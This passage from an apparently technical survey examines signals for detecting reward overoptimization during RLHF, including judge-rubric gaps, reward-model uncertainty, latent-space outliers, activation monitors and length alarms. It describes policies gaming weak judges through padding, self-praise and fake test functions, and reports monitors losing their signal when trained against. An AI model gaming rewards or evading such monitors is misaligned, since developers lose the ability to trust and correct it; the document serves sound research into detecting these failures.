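Suppose the health assistant's answers have an average log probability of −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the second number to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, so the assistant has become more likely to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it writes with it. When the policy starts mainly exploiting a weak judge, it stops moving toward those answers and the gap stops closing.

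This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. They did in both weak-judge runs, where a panel of three stronger judges gave them an average score of about 0.81 on medical questions and 0.67 on science questions throughout training. Even the original models scored 0.75 and 0.65 when they could see the rubric.

The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked partway through training and then leveled off or reversed in the two weak-judge runs, but kept closing until the end in the two strong-judge runs. The signal therefore separated the bad runs from the controls, although each combination of judge and subject had only one run.

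The timing is less impressive. In the weak-judge medical run, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with a 14-billion-parameter policy, both peaked at step 200. With 32 billion parameters, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. A developer can recognize a peak only after it has passed. If the rule waits for two consecutive declines and checkpoints are 25 steps apart, the alarm comes at least 50 steps after the gap's peak. At the earliest, it would come 50 steps after the panel's score peaked in the two smaller models and 25 steps before in the largest.

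The result also depends on which score is treated as gold. In the 7-billion-parameter run, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200. By that measure, the self-internalization gap peaked 50 steps too late, even without counting any wait to confirm the peak.

However, the signal works very well for choosing a checkpoint. Stopping at its peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score across the three model sizes, while stopping at the peak of the training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These losses are all small because the panel's score was fairly flat after its peak. The method also needs a rubric for each prompt, and it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

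### Uncertainty in the reward model

Another approach is to monitor how uncertain the reward model's scores are. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model's score comes with no principled measure of reliability. Researchers can estimate reliability by training several reward models and measuring their disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did to penalize risky answers, or by estimating the uncertainty of a single model's last layer.

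Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, took the second route. A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, e, and its last layer turns that list into a score. Their uncertainty measure is

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is a constant and M summarizes the lists for all the answers in the preference data. U is large for answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

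Suppose there are only two directions, and M contains 100 units of evidence in the first and 4 in the second. With b equal to 1, an answer one unit along the first direction has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1, while an answer one unit along the second has an uncertainty of √(1/4), or 0.5. If the second direction reflects heavy formatting that was rare in the preference data, uncertainty will rise as the assistant uses more of it.

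Zhang and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setup with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. They saved the policy's answers every 10 steps of PPO training on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset. Uncertainty generally rose as the difference between proxy and gold reward grew. An ensemble of three smaller reward models did worse. On the summarization data, its disagreement didn't rise steadily with the difference, and using five models didn't fix this.

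This shows that uncertainty follows the gap between the rewards, but the gap can widen long before gold reward falls. The plots also have no alarm threshold, so they don't give a lead time. Uncertainty might rise in healthy runs too, because any policy that learns to write better answers than those in the preference data moves away from that data. Uncertainty stayed stable when the researchers trained with their own method for preventing overoptimization, but that method steers the policy away from uncertain rewards, so the run isn't an independent control.

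Disagreement among reward models has a more basic limitation, which is that it can't reveal errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that developers can't estimate the risk from these errors without information from outside the ensemble. It also cites earlier work in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all the members came from the same language model. If every reward model in an ensemble has learned to score longer answers higher, they will all reward the health assistant's padding, and their disagreement will stay low even though a simple word count would show the change.

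Small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71% for a single answer. A monitor that averages over hundreds of answers should be considerably more precise, but averaging can't remove an error that the models share.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that is meant to make unusual answers easier to see. It compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training keeps information that helps predict human preferences and discards the rest by maximizing

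I(S; Y) − βI(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S is the compressed version and Y is the human preference. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how strongly training discards irrelevant information. The possible values of S make up the model's *latent space*.

In this space, answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized mostly lay far from the original model's answers. Miao and colleagues turned this observation into the *Cluster Separation Index*. They group the current policy's answers into clusters, find the center of each cluster, and measure the distance from that center to the nearest answer by the original model. Then

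index = sum over clusters of (number of answers × distance).

If all 200 of the assistant's answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 100. If a tenth of them later move to a separate cluster at a distance of 10, the index almost triples, to 180 × 0.5 + 20 × 10 = 290.

In a run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The jump shows when outliers appeared, but the run used real human preferences, so there was no gold reward to show when quality began to decline. Quality may have peaked hundreds of steps before the jump or only shortly before it. Miao and colleagues call the detection timely but acknowledge "some latency" in their limitations.

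The InfoRM paper repeated the measurement with prompts from 16 datasets, and the index jumped when outliers appeared in each. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, but the index measures outliers by design, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm when quality fell. The index stayed much lower when the policy was trained on InfoRM's reward. This comparison is useful but not a perfect control, because a policy trained against InfoRM could learn to exploit weaknesses that InfoRM's latent space doesn't reveal.

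For early stopping, the researchers divide the latest change in the index by the average of all previous changes, and stop training if the ratio exceeds 10. In the assistant's run, if earlier changes averaged 5 points, the jump from 100 to 290 would give a ratio of 38 and stop the run. If the same increase came in 19 changes of 10 points, the ratio would never exceed 2. The rule could therefore miss a shortcut that spreads slowly.

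The method requires an additional reward model, InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's latent space didn't reliably correspond to overoptimized answers. A developer can still train the policy on a standard reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as in the run with the jump.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced their earlier Cluster Separation Index with a measure that is easier to interpret. They measure how far each answer lies from the original model's answers, relative to how much those answers vary in each direction. They flag an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under the original distribution, and report the share of flagged answers. If the original answers follow a bell curve, about 1% of them would be flagged by chance, so the monitor has a baseline of about 1%.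 The Cluster Separation Index has no such baseline and grows with the number of answers in the sample.

A signal from the policy itself takes much less compute to measure. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) adds up the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer and subtracts the same total for the numbers leaving it. This difference, averaged over the tokens of an answer, rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and the paper treats an excessive rise as a sign of reward hacking. As with length, it is hard to decide how large a rise is excessive.

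### A monitor that developers prepare in advance

The activation directions in the PRIME study came from a checkpoint that was already hacking. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) avoids this problem by building the monitor before reinforcement learning begins.

Researchers asked a separate language model to write solutions to coding problems in which the solver exploited the tests, considered an exploit but rejected it, or never considered one. They recorded the activations of a 20-billion-parameter model that rarely hacked as it read these texts. They used the recordings to train a small network that condenses the activations so far into a compact state, predicts the next state, and gives each token a hacking score from 0 to 1. They then froze this network and applied it to a version of the model that often hacked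 after 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

The monitor's token scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.995 on 553 answers from the later model. The monitor flagged every answer labeled as a hack, with 14 false positives, 10 of which contained reasoning about an exploit. Two simpler monitors built from the same recordings did worse. The 0.995 probably overstates how well the monitor would do on difficult cases, because the test left out passages in which the model only considered hacking.

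The monitor's early warning was measured within a single answer. With a version of the monitor trained without hacking labels, the model's internal state began to resemble hacking shortly before the first token researchers had labeled as hacking. This could allow a program to interrupt an answer, but it doesn't show how many training steps of warning a developer would get. The main test compared only the original model with the model at step 360, so it can't show when the change began during training.

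A monitor like this could still give early warning by counting hacks while they are rare. If it reliably flagged individual answers, a developer could set an alarm at a 2% hacking rate and learn of the problem well before the rate reached 25%. In this experiment, though, fixed rules that search the final answers for known exploits could do much the same, since the researchers used such rules to label the answers. The monitor is more valuable when no reliable text check exists, but someone still has to anticipate the exploit well enough to describe it in the training texts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the monitor with other activation monitors but not with measures of length, formatting or repetition.

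The researchers also found that a frozen monitor can stop working if developers train against it. In some runs, they added the monitor's score to the training loss, so the policy learned to lower the score. By step 720, known hacks no longer set off the original alarms. When they instead used the monitor to adjust the rewards, it still detected nearly all the hacks at step 720, and hacking stayed rare with all three random seeds. Developers who want to keep a monitor as a warning should probably leave it out of the training loss.

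### Length and internal signals on the same runs

No one seems to have directly compared when surface features and internal signals change during training yet. Miao and colleagues came close in their InfoRM experiments, where they plotted average answer length at different training steps for about a dozen sets of prompts. Answers stayed much shorter with InfoRM than with a standard reward model. But they used these plots to study length bias and didn't check whether length rose before the Cluster Separation Index jumped.

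Mahmoud and colleagues compared total length growth with the self-internalization gap to check that longer answers weren't causing the gap to close. On medical questions, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. On science questions, they became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. Answers grew more with the weak judge in both subjects, but no single length threshold separates the weak-judge runs from the strong-judge controls. A threshold low enough to catch the weak-judge science run, at 2.4 times the starting length, would also flag the strong-judge medical run.

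A rough calculation suggests that a lower length threshold would give an earlier warning in the medical runs but also cause a false alarm. If length grew at a steady rate over 475 steps, an alarm at 1.5 times the starting length would go off near step 77 with the weak judge, about 170 steps before the panel's score peaked, but it would also go off in the strong-judge run. An alarm at 3 times the starting length would not go off in the strong-judge run, but with the weak judge it would go off near step 306, after the peak. The self-internalization gap would give a warning near step 300 without requiring a length threshold.

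## Whether a warning holds for new runs and for human judgment

Every threshold so far comes from a finished run, and AI models judged the quality of most of those runs. A developer would use the threshold on a new run, perhaps with a different training recipe, and would want it to predict what people think of the answers. A threshold that worked perfectly in the original experiment could still fail under these conditions.

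### A different recipe

Suppose the health assistant's length alarm goes off at step 300 and gold reward peaks at step 400. If a higher learning rate makes both happen in half as many steps, the alarm goes off at step 150 and the peak comes at step 200, so the lead time falls from 100 steps to 50. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps would first see the alarm at step 200, when gold reward is already at its peak.

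A new training recipe can also change when overoptimization begins without changing when the surface feature spreads. In CHERRL's runs with a planted bonus for a rigid format, the format reached 20% prevalence at about step 170 whatever the size of the bonus. An alarm set at 20% prevalence would have a lead time of 145 steps with the smallest bonus and 93 with the largest, although part of this difference comes from how Wang and colleagues define the onset of overoptimization.

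*SimHack* has the best evidence on how much the recipe matters, because it draws on 325 real training runs with 33 recipes. In most of them, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function that accepted a wrong program. The onset of hacking, defined as the step at which half of the sampled programs are hacks, depended on the order of the problems, the number of programs sampled per problem and the learning rate. Sampling more programs per problem tended to make onset earlier, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. Onset was also earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks.

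*SimHack* is also the name of the paper's simulator, which tries to predict the onset of hacking before training starts. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will write a correct program, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws some programs, compares their rewards, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, since learning to hack one problem can spread to others. It learned the size of these adjustments from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It then simulated 100 runs of each new training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model, using only samples taken from that model before reinforcement learning.

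Across eight new recipes, the simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. The predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85, so the simulator was good at ranking recipes by how soon they would hack. One recipe with a low learning rate makes both average errors look slightly too small. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because most runs never reached the onset and were therefore counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

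For an onset at step 400, an error of 12.9% is about 50 steps, which is as long as the entire lead time of some alarms. The prediction is too rough to replace an alarm, but a developer could use it to decide when to start checking more often or which recipe to avoid. The researchers also designed several new problem orders and tested the four that looked best in simulation in real runs. With these orders, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary ones.

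The simulator needs example runs on the same pool of problems and a program that can recognize hacks. The health assistant's developers would have neither at first. But the result suggests that developers could set thresholds for a new recipe by trying it on a much smaller model first. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model. *SimHack* didn't track surface features, so it is still unclear whether they transfer between model sizes as well as the onset does.

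Retraining the reward model may also affect whether a warning holds. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization became milder over successive rounds of retraining, but the improvement leveled off after three rounds. A length threshold set in the first round could give more false alarms in the third, when the same growth in length may do less harm.

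### A gold scorer with the same tastes as the proxy

If the gold scorer also overrates padded answers, its score will peak later than true quality does. In the earlier three-answer example of drift, a padded answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.2, and gold reward peaks at an optimization strength of η = 1.34. Suppose a biased gold scorer gives padded answers 0.6 instead. Its score then peaks at about η = 1.94, when 40% of answers are padded. An alarm that goes off when a third of answers are padded would do so at about η = 1.7, before the biased score peaks but after true quality has started to fall. If the scorer gave padded answers a full point, its score would never fall, and the run would count as a healthy control.

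Something like this may have happened in CHERRL. After training, Wang and colleagues tested the models on IFBench, whose instructions a program can check, and on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers to general requests. They also used WritingBench, a test of writing. These are the scores for the models trained on the VerInstruct data:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
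|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for planted words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a rigid format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The self-praise model was the worst at following instructions but had the highest Arena-Hard score. With Arena-Hard as the gold reward, that run would look healthy, and a correct warning about self-praise would count as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same patterns that the bonus rewarded. That is plausible, but the Arena-Hard requests may not have brought out the self-praise, and differences of a point or two could be noise. Counting the self-praise in the Arena-Hard answers would help separate these explanations. WritingBench scores fell for all three models with a bonus, so a second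 benchmark can reveal a decline that Arena-Hard misses.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a bias that doesn't depend on the judge. In all four of their main runs, including the two with the strong judge, judges given no rubric preferred the original model's answers. Rated without a rubric, the overall quality of medical answers fell 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original. A stronger judge therefore helped a lot, but a gold score that uses the same rubric as the proxy would still miss part of the harm.

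Length is especially risky to test against such a gold score. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, with a correlation of 0.53. For criteria that require errors or other faults to be absent, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Answers that met more of the presence criteria also contained more false claims, although the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. If the health assistant's developers used these rubrics for both proxy and gold, extra disclaimers would look like progress on both.

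Judges without a rubric aren't neutral about length either. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but they probably widened the gap between judging with and without a rubric. A developer who uses such a score as the gold standard will tend to find that alarms based on length work well.

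The usual remedy is to use a gold judge from a different model family, as Yang and colleagues did. This should remove quirks of a single family, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong training judge agreed with their panel of three frontier models on 92% of medical criteria, and their weak one agreed on 83%. The two judges were closer when compared with medical experts, scoring 80.2 and 76.3 on a version of F1 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong training judge. Agreement rates and F1 scores aren't directly comparable, but part of what makes a judge look strong may be its agreement with other AI models. The answers the experts graded came from older GPT-4 models, so this comparison doesn't show how the panel handles answers from a policy that has learned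 to exploit a judge.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two AI judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled a few difficult cases, and where the two judges agreed, the human label matched theirs in only 18 of 23. The sample is small, and because the cases were chosen to be difficult, the judges' overall accuracy is likely higher. Still, agreement between two AI judges on a difficult case doesn't guarantee that a person would agree with them.

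### Human ratings

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) observed overoptimization using human judgments rather than a synthetic gold reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained several policies to summarize online posts, using an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the starting point than others. People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization, human approval fell while the reward model predicted further gains.

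Each point on that curve is a separate policy, so the curve can't show at which step of a run people began to like the summaries less, or whether length changed first. Length would have been worth watching, because the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

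Human ratings are also noisy. In one comparison from the same study, labelers agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time. If every pair of answers is equally hard to judge, this means that each labeler picks the answer most people would prefer about 79% of the time. Suppose most people would prefer the newer of two checkpoints on 55% of prompts. Without labeler noise, a developer would need about 400 comparisons for the gap between 55% and an even split to be twice its standard error. With the noise, labelers choose the newer checkpoint only 52.9% of the time, and the developer needs about 1,200 comparisons. Testing 20 pairs of neighboring checkpoints this way would take about 24,000 comparisons.

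That cost probably explains why no one seems to have published human ratings from 2025 or 2026 that are dense enough to show when a gold peak occurred. Akter and colleagues' human labels, for example, are too sparse for this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites cost and delay as reasons for using GPT-4o instead of people. It compared pairs of answers from different checkpoints and converted the results to Elo ratings. The same design would suit human raters, who usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to score answers consistently.

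More recent human data covers only the beginning and end of training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%. A majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. People saw no difference on about 41% of prompts, compared with 23% for the judges. If the same is true between neighboring checkpoints, an AI judge may detect a decline well before ordinary users notice it. However, the raters weren't experts, and the researchers treat the result as a small diagnostic check.

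*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closer to checking a judge over the course of training. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the AI judge's score. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings, about the same as one person's with the other two. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers trust it for changes over training but not for absolute levels. This is encouraging for dating a gold peak, which depends only on whether scores rise or fall. But the 150 responses came from 11 models and covered a wide range of scores, so a high correlation was easier to reach than it would be among neighboring checkpoints of one run.

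People also differ in ways that more ratings can't average out. A patient may prefer a long, reassuring answer from the health assistant, while a doctor notices that it gives the wrong dose. Gold reward could peak at step 600 when patients rate the answers and at step 300 when doctors do, so an alarm at step 400 would be early for patients and late for doctors. The developer has to decide whose judgment counts before testing the alarm.

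A practical compromise is to have an AI judge score every checkpoint and have people compare only a few that are far apart, such as the judge's best checkpoint and the last one. Larger differences take far fewer ratings to detect. If most people would prefer the earlier checkpoint on 60% of prompts, about 300 comparisons are enough, even with noisy labelers. These comparisons can confirm a decline that people care about, but they can't show exactly when quality peaked.

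### Exploits that no one listed, and features that developers penalize

A developer can only count features that somebody thought of, and many exploits have no obvious surface feature. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit for a criterion and all three stronger judges refused it. In 36% of these, the answer met only part of the criterion. In about 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. If a criterion asks the health assistant for a dose and a daily maximum, an answer with only the dose might still get credit, and that answer can have any length or layout. The mix of these errors barely changed during training, but there were about seven times as many under the weak judge as under the strong one.

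Code can hide exploits just as well. One hack in *SimHack*'s second set of runs is a short program that returns a memorized number for three particular inputs and zero for all others.

An alternative to listing features beforehand is to search for them during the run. CHERRL's detection agent did this and found most of the planted shortcuts without being told what to look for. But Wang and colleagues note that their successful examples mostly involve words or structures that leave visible traces. They add that detecting subtler exploits may require comparing meanings more closely or getting help from people.

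Mahmoud and colleagues' *exploitation rate* covers the criteria that the training judge has started to credit since the last checkpoint. It is the share of these that all three stronger judges reject, and calculating it requires no list of features. In the medical run, the rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. It takes much more compute than counting words, but a developer could wait to calculate it until a check that needs less compute raises an alarm.

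Another difficulty arises when a developer responds to a warning by penalizing the feature. Suppose the health assistant now loses λ points of proxy reward for every token. In the simplified model of drift, average length then changes at the rate

Cov(length, R) − λ × Var(length),

where R is the proxy reward without the penalty. If the covariance is 20 and the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens, a penalty of 0.002 points per token makes this rate zero. Length stays flat for the moment, but the policy can still earn reward by adding disclaimers or sounding more certain than it should. A length alarm would stay silent even if these changes made the answers worse. Experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* show that penalizing what a monitor flags can make the monitor less informative.

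Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some features out of the reward and using them only for monitoring. They should also set new thresholds after adding a penalty, using control runs with the same penalty. Neither step helps if the policy moves to an exploit that none of the remaining features measures.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A convincing test would train many runs in which the researchers know what is wrong with the proxy, and then try the alarm on kinds of failure that played no part in its design. It could work like this:

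1. Choose six biases to plant in the proxy. At least two should leave no obvious trace in wording or layout, such as credit for criteria that an answer only half meets.
2. Train ten runs with each bias, using different random seeds and at least two recipes.
3. Train 90 control runs of the same length. Some should have no bonus, and others should have a bonus for a harmless change in style, so that features drift without a loss of quality.
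4. Use four of the biases and 30 of the controls to choose the features and thresholds. Publish these choices, along with the definition of the gold peak, before training the remaining runs.
5. Apply the alarm to the 20 runs with the other two biases and to the other 60 controls, using only the data available at each step.
6. Score the checkpoints with gold judges from other model families, both with and without a rubric.
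7. For the 20 runs with new biases, have people compare the checkpoint at the alarm with the one at the gold peak, and the one at the gold peak with the last.

If none of the 60 controls sets off the alarm, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. The human evaluation would take about 12,000 comparisons, 300 for each pair of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours for what appear to be 14 training runs, so 150 similar runs would take about 21,000 GPU-hours. That is expensive for a university group but affordable for a company that trains large models.

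Existing studies have done most of these things separately:

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds | *SimHack* repeated each of eight recipes ten times | Surface features |
| Several planted biases | Wang and colleagues planted four types in two tasks | Repeated runs of each combination |
| Control runs | Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the training judge | Enough controls for a false-alarm rate |
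| Thresholds fixed in advance | Wang and colleagues fixed 12 pairs for dating the onset | Fixed thresholds for an alarm |
| Held-out failures | *SimHack* predicted recipes it hadn't learned from | Whole biases held out |
| Human ratings | *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* had people rate responses without knowing the training step | Enough ratings to confirm a decline within a run |

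Part of the test may not need new training. *SimHack*'s researchers recorded the text, label and reward of the sampled programs at every step of their 325 runs, and they plan to release the data. Anyone could then measure program length, comments and repetition over time, choose thresholds on some recipes and test them on others. The gold peak would be the step with the highest share of correct programs, and runs in which that share never falls could serve as controls. The data covers only two loopholes, both in programming, so an alarm that worked there would still need testing on open-ended answers like the health assistant's.
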